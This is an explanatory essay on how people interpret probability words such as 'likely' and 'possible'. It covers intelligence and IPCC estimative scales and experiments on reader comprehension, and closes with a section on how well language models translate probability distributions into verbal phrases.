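membership = (*U* − *p*)/(*U* − *B*) for *p* between *B* and *U*

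Suppose Anna thinks "likely" can mean anything from 55% to 90% and best fits 70%. Ben's range is 60% to 95%, with a best fit of 85%. The membership of 80% in "likely" is then (90 − 80)/(90 − 70) = 0.5 for Anna and (80 − 60)/(85 − 60) = 0.8 for Ben.

| Probability | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
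| 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The average function is wider than either reader's and never reaches 1, even though each reader has a probability that fits "likely" perfectly. Rapoport and colleagues call such averaging meaningless. Ho and colleagues average the functions anyway, to find which word best suits a whole population at each probability. The average can be used for that, but it does not describe what any one person understands.

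To act on a probability word, a reader has to narrow its range. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, propose that people ignore the probabilities that fit the word poorly and choose one of the rest, favoring those that fit better. If Anna ignores every probability with a membership below 0.5, she is left with 62.5% to 80%. She might then read "the ceasefire is likely to hold" as 65% one day and 78% another, even though her understanding of "likely" hasn't changed.

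The width of the range depends on the word. In the 1986 study, the typical person's range was about 10 points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

### The two readings of "possible"

Mosteller and Youtz found that the average probabilities people assigned to a given word were generally similar across studies. They singled out "possible" as an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. Its average ranged from 27% to 55% across nine studies.

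"Possible" has two ordinary uses. In the strict sense, it describes anything that is not impossible, including an event with a 95% chance. Someone who reads it this way learns almost nothing about the size of the probability, so a figure near 50% is a natural answer if a researcher insists on a number. In conversation, though, a speaker who thought a ceasefire was likely to hold would normally say so. A listener who reasons this way takes "it's possible" to mean "possible but not likely" and gives a low number. If half the readers answer 50% and the other half 10%, the average is 30%, which matches neither interpretation.

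The membership functions vary more in shape than this account suggests. Of the 40 functions that Rapoport and colleagues obtained for "possible", 22 had a single peak, six rose, three fell and nine had no clear shape. But the researchers tested the word only on probabilities between 32% and 77%, so they could not have detected a reader who thought it best described a 10% chance.

"Possible" can also mark the top of a range. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) asked people which outcomes they associate with a phrase, rather than which probabilities. People tended to attach "possible" to the highest outcomes in a range and "certain" to the lowest. If a forecaster expects between 10 and 30 mm of rain, "it is possible that we'll get 30 mm" sounds natural, but 30 mm is the extreme case. A reader who takes "possible" to mean about 40%, as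 is usual, will greatly overestimate the chance of that much rain. Dhami and Mandel report in their review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, that people are less inclined to pick extreme outcomes when they see a single number without a word.

### Directionality

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead readers to opposite decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999) asked participants whether a migraine sufferer should try a new and controversial treatment. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" it would help said they would recommend it, compared with only about a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. People put both phrases at roughly 30% to 35%, so the difference in advice came from the phrases' directionality. "Some possibility" directs attention to the treatment working, and "quite uncertain" to its failing.

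A simple way to find a phrase's direction is to ask people to give reasons for a forecast that uses it, as Teigen and Brun did in earlier experiments. If a tennis player "has a chance" of winning, people mention her skill, but if it is "uncertain" that she will win, they mention her opponent's. Direction does not depend on how high the probability is. "A small chance" is low but positive, and "not quite certain" is high but negative. Another test is to add "very", which makes a positive phrase convey a higher probability and a negative phrase a lower one. For example, "very likely" is higher than "likely", and "very unlikely" is lower than "unlikely".

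Both phrases in Marianne's case are faithful to the number, but each also carries advice that a writer who wants only to inform may not mean to give. Dhami and Mandel report that readers find the recommendations implied by words clearer than those implied by numbers. Participants in another migraine group, who saw only a numerical probability, had more of the decision left to them, and 58% recommended the treatment while 42% advised against it.

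Numbers are not completely neutral either. Teigen and Brun asked people to complete sentences such as "The team has a 30% chance of success, because…". People gave reasons for success about as often as reasons for failure, but gave mostly reasons for success when the percentage was higher. The wording around a number can also determine whether readers focus on the event happening or not happening. After "only a 30% chance of rain", a reader expects to hear that the picnic can go ahead, and after "a chance of rain as high as 30%", that it should move indoors. "Only" implies that someone expected a higher figure, and "as high as" implies that someone expected a lower one.

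Teigen and colleagues (2007) found that giving only the upper or lower limit of a range also reveals the speaker's attitude. If a product costs between $100 and $150, "more than $100" makes it sound expensive and "less than $150" makes it sound affordable. Likewise, a writer with a 30% forecast could truthfully write "more than 25%" or "less than 35%".

Readers can sometimes tell from positive or negative wording whether a probability has risen or fallen. Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert (2010) found that people describe a probability that has risen from 30% to 60% as "probable", and one that has fallen from 90% to 60% as "not certain". If the ceasefire forecast has not changed, however, "it is not certain that the ceasefire will hold" may wrongly suggest that the outlook has worsened.

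Direction also affects how people judge a forecaster afterwards. Dhami and Mandel describe experiments in which an improbable event happened. Forecasters who had called it "doubtful" lost more credibility than those who had said there was "a small chance", and those who had said "unlikely" lost more than those who had given it a probability of 20%. This gives forecasters a reason to write "there is a chance" when failing to predict an event would embarrass them.

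### How context changes a word

Most studies that ask people to assign numbers to probability words present the words in a list, which may make people look more consistent than they are. Wallsten and Budescu cite two studies, one of them Beyth-Marom's, in which people disagreed more about most expressions when they read them in a specific context. The average number people assign to a word can also change. Wintle and colleagues contrast their average of 73% for "likely" in intelligence reports with 54% in an earlier study that used sentences from climate reports. They suggest that the subject matter or the official tables shown to participants may explain the difference.

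The number readers attach to a probability word depends partly on the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen. People gave "probable" a higher number in a forecast of December snow in the North Carolina mountains than in one of October snow. Even experts with an official definition make this adjustment. The National Weather Service reserves "chance" for rain probabilities of 30% to 50%. In 1986, Wallsten and his colleagues gave weather forecasters medical sentences containing the word. The forecasters read it as 39% for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, which is common, and as 18% for life-threatening effects from a flu shot, which are very rare.

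A reader who knows that such reactions to a flu shot are extremely rare has good reason to doubt that anyone means 39%. But a competent forecaster has already taken the base rate into account. A reader who adjusts for it again counts the same evidence twice, and so takes "a chance" of a rare event to be less probable than the forecaster intended. A percentage gives the reader less room to make this second adjustment.

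Studies disagree about whether the severity of an outcome affects how people interpret a probability phrase. Weber and Hilton (1990) found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the medical consequences were worse. Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, so severity and base rate were hard to separate. Sutherland and colleagues (1991) found no such effect among cancer patients, who responded similarly whether a phrase described the chance of death or of illness from a blood transfusion. Dhami and Mandel review other experiments in which readers judged severe events less probable than milder ones.

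Tact may account for some of the conflict. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) argued that people expect bad news to be softened. A patient whose doctor says that a tumour is "possibly" malignant may suspect that the doctor means "probably". Speakers do soften such news. In one experiment, people had to tell a friend that his shares had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare his feelings were more likely to say "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform him more often said "evenly probable".

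This suggests a way to reconcile the results. Readers who suspect tact will raise their estimates for severe outcomes when researchers fix the phrase, as Weber and Hilton did. But speakers who choose their own phrase may pick a weaker one for a severe outcome, and listeners who correct for only part of the softening will then estimate too low a probability. None of these studies compared the two procedures directly, so this explanation is tentative. A doctor who softens bad news cannot know whether the patient will correct for it too much, too little or not at all.

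The number readers attach to a probability word also depends on whether the outcome is good or bad. Mullet and Rivet (1991) tested 24 French expressions in predictions about children's exams, and people gave higher numbers when the prediction was about passing than when it was about failing. In an experiment on intelligence forecasts, however, people gave higher numbers to low-probability words and lower numbers to high-probability words when the forecasts concerned failure instead of success. This made the difference between the words less clear to readers.

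Wallsten and Budescu cite two studies in which people who received a verbal forecast took it to mean a probability closer to 50% than the sender intended. A writer who relies on her own sense of a word will therefore tend to overestimate how far from 50% readers will place it.

### Why senders choose words and receivers want numbers

Despite these problems, most people prefer to give probabilities in words, though most prefer to receive them as numbers. In a 1993 survey of 442 students by Wallsten and colleagues, 65% preferred words for giving probabilities and 70% preferred numbers for receiving them. About a third had both preferences, and almost nobody preferred to give numbers and receive words. Other researchers found the same mismatch between doctors and patients, and between basketball experts and people who used their predictions.

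The students in the survey explained their preferences by saying that words are easier and more natural to produce and that numbers are more precise. A speaker who knows roughly what she means by "likely" can use it without deciding between 65% and 75%, but her listener doesn't know what she means and would prefer a number.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, give two more reasons why senders use words instead of numbers. Senders often believe their audience cannot handle numbers, and some may prefer words because they are hard to check. No outcome would prove an adviser wrong for saying that a ceasefire "may well hold", but if she gave many forecasts of 70%, readers could check whether about 70% of those events happened.

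The preference for words weakens when the subject is serious or the evidence is statistical. Dhami and Mandel cite research in which doctors were less inclined to use words for a drug's more severe side effects. People are also more likely to use numbers when uncertainty comes from variation in outcomes, such as how many patients recover, than when it comes from their own lack of knowledge.

### The case for words

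The main argument for using words is that they suit vague evidence. Someone with only a rough impression that the ceasefire will hold might mislead people by saying "70%" instead of "likely", because a precise figure suggests a calculation. In the 1993 survey, people generally preferred words unless their opinion rested on solid evidence or the occasion was important enough to justify the effort of being precise.

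Zimmer (1983) argued that people reason better in words than in numbers. Humans discussed uncertainty long before mathematicians developed probability theory in the seventeenth century, so he thought that forcing people to use numbers would take more effort and make them more prone to bias. His experiments seemed to support this, but other researchers found little difference in accuracy when they repeated the tests with richer vocabularies and closer comparisons. In one of these studies, people who answered factual questions were somewhat more overconfident in words than in numbers, once the researchers set aside answers in the middle of the scale.

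Experiments on decisions provide better evidence for words. Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten (1988) had people bid for lotteries whose probabilities appeared as words, numbers or pictures. Bidders won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less with numbers than with words, a small advantage. In another study, sports journalists forecast basketball events, and students who used the forecasts to rank gambles did about equally well with words and numbers. Wallsten and Budescu explain that people usually settle on a probability near the centre of a word's range, so their errors balance out over many decisions.

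That explanation also limits the defence, because a government that has to decide once whether to withdraw its troops cannot rely on errors balancing out over a series of decisions. In some of these experiments, people also paid more attention to the size of the prize when they were given words, and more to the probability when they were given numbers. They did equally well on average with both because the researchers had designed half of the sets of gambles to reward attention to the prize and half to reward attention to the probability. Words are therefore the worse choice when the decision should depend mainly on the probability.

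A writer can also express vagueness in numbers. Wallsten and Budescu, who are generally sympathetic to using words, acknowledge that a numerical range shows both where an estimate lies and how imprecise it is. But "likely" could mean a firm 70% or a 70% that might reasonably be anything from 55% to 80%, so readers can't tell how confident the writer is in the estimate.

Words also do not reliably help people who struggle with mathematics. Dhami and Mandel report that more numerate people are also better at distinguishing between verbal probabilities, and that numerical forecasts do not seem to put less numerate people at a particular disadvantage. Words express very small risks poorly, since people read even the most extreme phrases as meaning far more than one in a thousand. Verbal forecasts are also hard to combine, because people who receive two for the same event tend to reach a more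 extreme conclusion than people who receive two numerical ones. For example, they may treat two forecasts of "likely" as meaning "very likely".

Dhami and Mandel conclude that precise numbers work better when a decision has serious consequences, but accept that words may be ideal in most everyday conversation. They recommend numerical ranges when a precise figure would misrepresent what the forecaster knows. But some readers mistake the top or bottom of a range for its most likely value. A reader of "55% to 80%" might plan as if a ceasefire had an 80% chance of holding, unless the sentence also gives the 70% estimate.

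## Fixed vocabularies in intelligence and climate reports

An organisation can try to settle what "likely" means by publishing a scale that gives each probability word a range of percentages. Intelligence officers call an agreed set of such words estimative language. American and British intelligence agencies have such scales, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In tests, readers follow the scales much better when the percentages appear beside the word than when they have to look them up.

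### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In a March 1951 estimate, American intelligence officials called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior official in the CIA's Office of National Estimates, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which alarmed his questioner, who had assumed much lower odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that he then asked the same question of the other members of the board that had agreed the wording. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on words without agreeing on what they meant.

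Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, drew up a scale. They first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and used five bands, "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). The bands leave small gaps, for example between 12% and 20%. Kent was also a little inconsistent, listing "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" but defining it in a note to readers as about one chance in four.

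Kent reserved "possible" for important events to which nobody could attach odds, and he banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct" in front of it. He also allowed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, "we believe it likely" should mean 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. Kent avoided this problem by counting only "likely" and ignoring the verb.

In a footnote, Kent describes a problem that no set of bands can solve. If an important event has a 30% chance, "improbable" is correct on the chart but sounds far more negative than the analyst intends. This is an effect of directionality, and his only remedy was to use more words.

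Other specialists already had their own definitions. Interpreters of aerial photographs used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for his "almost certain". Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom he called the "poets", thought that prose about world affairs could convey only a general sense of the odds. Kent gave up trying to have the chart printed in every estimate.

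### The current scales

Official interest revived after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, set out the current American bands in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the British bands, called the probability yardstick. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the climate panel's scale.

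| US Directive 203 | UK probability yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
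| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

IPCC authors may also use "more likely than not" (above 50%), "extremely likely" (95–100%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

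These bands were still current in 2026. Technical amendments to the American directive have dealt with matters such as training and an ombudsman's role, and in July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists still listed the January 2015 version. The UK government had not updated its yardstick by June 2026. The IPCC kept its 2010 guidance for its sixth assessment. For its seventh, the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft for August to October, and it does not appear to have published a new scale.

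An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. An 85% chance is "very likely" on the American scale but only "likely" on the IPCC's. The British scale has no term for exactly 50%, because "realistic possibility" ends just below it and "likely" starts at about 55%.

The IPCC's bands also overlap. An outcome with a probability above 90% is both "likely" and "very likely", because the "likely" band runs to 100%. Wintle and colleagues point out that readers may assume "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. The 70% ceasefire forecast counts as "likely" on all three scales, but the middle of that band is 67.5% on the American scale and 83% on the IPCC's. A reader who took "likely" to mean 83% instead of 70% would add 0.13², or about 0.017, to the expected Brier score.

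### Likelihood and confidence in separate sentences

All three organisations also have words for confidence in the estimate. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. IPCC authors use five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far it agrees.

Under Directive 203, an analyst must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. This sentence breaks the rule:

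"We have low confidence that the ceasefire will probably hold for six months."

The analyst may mean that the ceasefire will probably hold but the evidence is thin. A hurried reader could easily conclude that it will probably fail. Two sentences remove the ambiguity:

"The ceasefire will probably hold for six months. We have low confidence in this judgment because our reporting comes from only one side."

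According to the National Intelligence University (2024), the rule grew out of senior officials' complaints that confidence statements confused them, and in 2013 the deputy director responsible for intelligence integration told analysts working on the president's daily briefing to separate confidence from likelihood. The 2015 directive extended the practice to all the agencies.

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, in which case they need not state the confidence. "Likely" on its own therefore implies strong evidence in an IPCC report, but not in an American intelligence report.

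Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences doesn't settle what "confidence" means. The National Intelligence University paper, which draws on information up to April 2019, calls it nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then admit to low confidence. Thin evidence should normally pull an estimate away from the extremes. But an analyst with no secret reporting could still be almost certain that a long-established government will survive the week, because such governments nearly always do. Her confidence is low if the term refers to the quality of her sources, but not if it refers to how stable her estimate is, since new information is unlikely to move it far.

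Confusion among writers is better documented than confusion among readers. The university's paper reports that agencies defined confidence levels differently, that analysts argued for years over how confidence differed from likelihood, and that most products appeared to default to "moderate", which gives a reader little information. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, describes similar criticism of the climate panel, whose authors had applied the scales inconsistently.

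Friedman and Zeckhauser got a more encouraging result when they tested their three components of confidence. Each component affected how national security professionals judged a decision, and inexperienced forecasters could tell the three apart. People can evidently use the distinction when someone spells it out, but they may not get the same information from the words "moderate confidence".

### Whether readers follow the scale

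In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities its authors meant. Some readers saw only the words, some could also consult the official scale, and some saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". Readers' estimates differed substantially from the scale even when they could consult it, and were closest to it when the numbers were in the sentence.

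Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 2014 with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). In a summary for an IPCC (2016) meeting in Oslo, Budescu reported that participants in every sample read the statements as much closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014) put the public's average for "very unlikely", which should mean less than 10%, at 41%.

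Errors of that size make a reader's probabilities much less accurate. If a finding has a 95% probability and a reader takes "very likely" to mean 70%, the expected Brier penalty increases by 0.25², or 0.0625.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American scale. Their 924 participants read eight statements from intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats: the words alone, the words with a link to the full scale, the words with a pop-up that showed the probability range when the reader hovered over them, or the words followed by the range in brackets.

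The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one. If someone reads "very unlikely" as 1% to 15% and the official band is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the pop-up and 66% with brackets.

One reason for the difference is that people rarely looked anything up. Only 47% of those with the link clicked it, and they did so for an average of two of the eight statements. About as many said they had used the pop-up, though the researchers had pointed it out. Even among people who used these aids at least once, the overlap was still only 44% for the link and 49% for the pop-up. Readers outside an experiment, with no instructions, would probably check even less often.

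Mandel and Irwin object that the overlap measure penalises precise answers. A reader who takes "even chance" to mean 45% to 55% scores only 50% against a band of 40% to 60%, though her whole range lies inside it. When they reanalysed Wintle's data using a measure without this penalty, the scores rose, but brackets still did better.

A simpler measure is the share of readers' best estimates that fall inside the official band:

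| Readers and scale | Words alone | Words, with the scale available separately | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, IPCC scale (2012) | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Readers in 24 countries, IPCC scale (2014) | Not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Mostly Australians, US scale (2019) | 59% | 64% | 82% |
| Canadians and Americans, NATO scale (2021) | Not reported | 40% | 69% |

The first two rows are from Budescu's team, the third from Wintle's and the last from Mandel and Irwin. Putting the range in the text instead of on a separate scale raised the figures by 11 to 29 percentage points. The figures differ more between studies than between formats, partly because the studies used different scales. The American band for "likely" matches many people's ordinary use of the word, whereas the IPCC reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. People also have firm opinions about climate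 change, and Budescu's team found that readers' interpretations varied with their political ideology and their beliefs about the subject.

Writing out both ends of a range can help. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave answers further from 50%, and so closer to the official meaning, when they saw "66–100%" instead of "greater than 66%".

A probability word may add nothing when its numerical range is already given. Mandel and Irwin tested 1,202 people on NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60% to 90%. Among those who had seen the full scale, 69% gave a best estimate inside the band when they read the range with the word, and the same share did when they read the range alone. Mandel and Irwin also cite a study of a cancer treatment's risks in which people overestimated the risk much more when a term such as "common" accompanied the figure.

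In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, readers who saw only words barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely". The median answer for both was close to 50%, and more than a third of these readers gave almost exactly 50%. These results may exaggerate how poorly words convey probability, because the forecast was that "half" of a group of civilians would survive or die. That could have suggested 50% to some readers, especially when the sentence contained no percentage.

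A bracketed range would also be ambiguous in the ceasefire forecast, because the analysts' range of reasonable opinion, 55% to 80%, is the same as the American band for "likely". "Likely (55–80%)" could mean that the estimate is uncertain within those limits, or that it is a firm 70% and the brackets only define the word.

Another approach is to set each word's probability range according to how readers interpret it. Ho and colleagues built scales this way, and readers understood them better than the scales then used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence. In one version, the boundary between two neighbouring words is the probability at which people are equally likely to choose either. The British yardstick was also meant to match the average reader's understanding. This approach works best in the middle of the probability range. It can't supply a word that most people will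 read as 99%, and individual interpretations still vary around any average. The IPCC's guidance recommends giving a numerical range or a full distribution when the information is good enough. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* (Shaping Tomorrow's World), by one of Budescu's co-authors, reports that the panel revised its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 paper.

### What rounding costs

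Even a reader who knows the scale by heart loses something, because "likely" doesn't distinguish 56% from 79%. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly over a band of width *w*, and the reader always assumes the midpoint. The error then lies anywhere between −*w*/2 and *w*/2 with equal chance, and its average square is

*w*²/12.

For the American "likely", *w* is 0.25, so rounding adds 0.0625/12, or about 0.005, to the expected Brier score. The IPCC's wider "likely" adds almost 0.01. If probabilities were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, rounding within the seven American bands would add about 0.003 on average, because most are narrower than "likely".

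These losses are small. Disagreement among the Canadian analysts over an undefined "likely" caused about seven times as much loss as rounding to the American band. A government agency that can fix only one of these problems should put the range in the text rather than change the width of the bands.

The calculation assumes that the exact probability was right. If analysts cannot tell 60% from 75%, the difference is noise and rounding loses nothing. Friedman and four colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. They rounded each forecast to the bands that common probability words imply, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, and scored it again against the known outcome. Rounding consistently made the forecasts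 less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

The forecasters' finer distinctions were therefore informative. But tournament questions had clear deadlines and definite answers, and participants could learn from their scores. An analyst who assesses a foreign leader's intentions may never find out whether she was right, and her estimates may not support such fine distinctions.

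An average score also understates how much rounding can matter in forecasts of rare disasters. On the American scale, "almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%. A reader who assumes 3% adds at most 0.0004 to the expected score, but a 5% chance of a nuclear accident is five times as serious as a 1% chance and may call for a different response.

### The dispute over numbers in intelligence

The UK government says it uses words to avoid false precision, since most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data and a reader might take "55%" to be more exact than it is. Kent abandoned his 11-step scale for much the same reason. A single figure is too precise when an analyst would defend anything from 55% to 80%, but a numerical range solves that problem better than a word does. The yardstick defines its words by numerical ranges, so a reader who knows it will take "likely" to mean 55%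 to 75% anyway.

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst makes the related complaint that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and proposes four broad categories instead of seven. Directive 203 doesn't usually require such accuracy, since "likely" is 25 points wide. But analysts do have to choose a side when an estimate falls near a boundary, and the former analyst recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely". Wider bands would mean fewer boundaries but more rounding. Percentages would remove the boundaries altogether, so forecasts of 79% and 81%, which are almost the same, would no longer be described in different words.

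Another worry is that readers will mistake a percentage for a scientific measurement. From 2004 to 2011, Barnes, who ran a Canadian intelligence unit, tried putting numbers beside probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that his staff resisted at first, partly because they feared readers would think someone had calculated the figures. By his account, people got used to the numbers, and the unit paid closer attention to its judgments. Barnes was assessing his own reform and had no comparison group, but his experience shows that an intelligence unit can work this way for years.

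Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that in the 1970s Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, director of the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency, asked why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. In 1976 the agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources. It later ended the trial, but some of its reports after that still gave judgments as percentages or chances out of ten, according to the National Intelligence University.

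Kent conceded that many readers are "poets" too and will miss a precise message however carefully the analyst words it. The format experiments partly support this. Even when Wintle's sentences gave the numerical range in brackets, 18% of readers' best estimates fell outside it. But readers did much worse with words alone, so the fact that some will still misread the message is a weak argument for leaving the numbers out.

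Kent thought that analysts use phrases like "serious possibility" because such language "absolves us completely of the responsibility". Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), a judgment should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that readers can check it against what happens. Fixed bands allow a rough check. If an American agency's use of "likely" is calibrated, between 55% and 80% of the events it describes that way should happen. Percentages allow a more precise check, and Friedman could measure officials' overconfidence because they had given numbers.

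Analysts may fear criticism for a single miss, such as when an event they put at 20% happens. They can defend a number more easily than "unlikely", provided that someone keeps a record of all their forecasts.

The scale doesn't help if analysts ignore it. A Cipher Brief contributor who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, although "likely" and "unlikely" appeared often. If that one person's experience is typical, a reader who looks up "likely" and finds 55% to 80% may be relying on a definition the analyst never applied.

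## How language models turn a number into a word

An intelligence analyst can look up what "likely" means in a directive, but a language model usually writes the word without any agreed scale. Researchers have tested how well models turn numbers into words and words into numbers. The best models handle likelihood well both ways, but researchers have not yet shown that any model can reliably express confidence in the estimate in words.

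### Choosing a phrase for a set of probabilities

The most detailed test of how language models turn numbers into words, published in July 2026 by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, copies a common setup in which one program makes a forecast and a language model explains it. Many forecasting programs produce a spread of probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for the chance of a flood, instead of a single figure. The language model had to reduce 100 such figures to two phrases, one for how likely the flood was and one for how uncertain the prediction was.

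The researchers drew the figures from Beta distributions, which are curves over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Two numbers fix the shape of each curve. The mode, *m*, is its peak, and the researchers treated it as the likelihood. The concentration, *k*, sets how tightly the figures cluster, and works like the number of past cases behind the forecast. In the standard notation,

α = *m*(*k* − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − *m*)(*k* − 2) + 1.

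When *k* is 2, α and β both equal 1 and the curve is flat, so every probability is equally plausible. The researchers made 100 distributions by combining ten modes, from 5% to 95%, with ten concentrations, from 50 to 950.

Each request involved one of six scenarios: floods, cancer, a severe drug reaction, a bet, restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights. The models chose from the seven main likelihood terms of the IPCC scale, and from seven other phrases that ranged from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers repeated every request ten times at each of ten temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). Six of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial one.

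| Model | Likelihood score | Certainty score | Consistency of the likelihood phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

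The last column gives the share of pairs of repeated requests that produced the same phrase. Consistency does not guarantee a good score, since R1-7B nearly always repeated itself and had the worst likelihood score. GPT-5.4 gave a single phrase for each mode and moved step by step up the list of phrases as the mode rose. On certainty, every model used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the spread of the figures. The settings changed most models' scores, but not in a consistent direction, and high stakes did not make the models systematically better or worse.

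The researchers tested whether the models failed because they could not work out the mode and spread from 100 raw figures. They stated *m* and *k* in the request, and no model improved. They conclude that the difficulty lies in putting the quantities into words. This is convincing for the smaller models' likelihood scores, because a stated mode of 75% needs no further analysis. It is less convincing for certainty, because each request showed only one distribution, so a model given a *k* of 250 had nothing to indicate whether that was high or low.

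### What the score rewards

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call their main score "calibration", but it does not compare forecasts with outcomes. It tests whether a model uses its phrases in the right order. Take every pair of distributions that received different phrases. The pair earns 1 if the stronger phrase went to the higher value, 0.5 if the values were equal and 0 if the order was wrong. The researchers divide the total by the number of pairs, then multiply by

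log(number of phrases used) / log(7).

The multiplier in the 2026 formula gives 0 to a model that always answers "likely", so a model can't score well by repeating one safe answer. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found this problem in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, where they gave GPT-4 lists of measurements and asked it to choose a phrase for the chance that the next one would fall in a certain range. GPT-4 was almost perfect on one of their four measures because it gave the same answer however the range changed.

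The multiplier also penalises some sensible behaviour. Someone who followed the IPCC scale strictly would need only five of the seven phrases for modes between 5% and 95%, because the scale reserves "exceptionally unlikely" for probabilities up to 1% and "virtually certain" for those of at least 99%. Even if they ordered the phrases perfectly, they would score at most log 5/log 7, or 0.83. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 by using all seven, so it must have applied the two most extreme phrases to probabilities that the IPCC would describe more mildly. Higher temperatures also slightly raised most models' scores, partly because the added randomness led the models to use more phrases.

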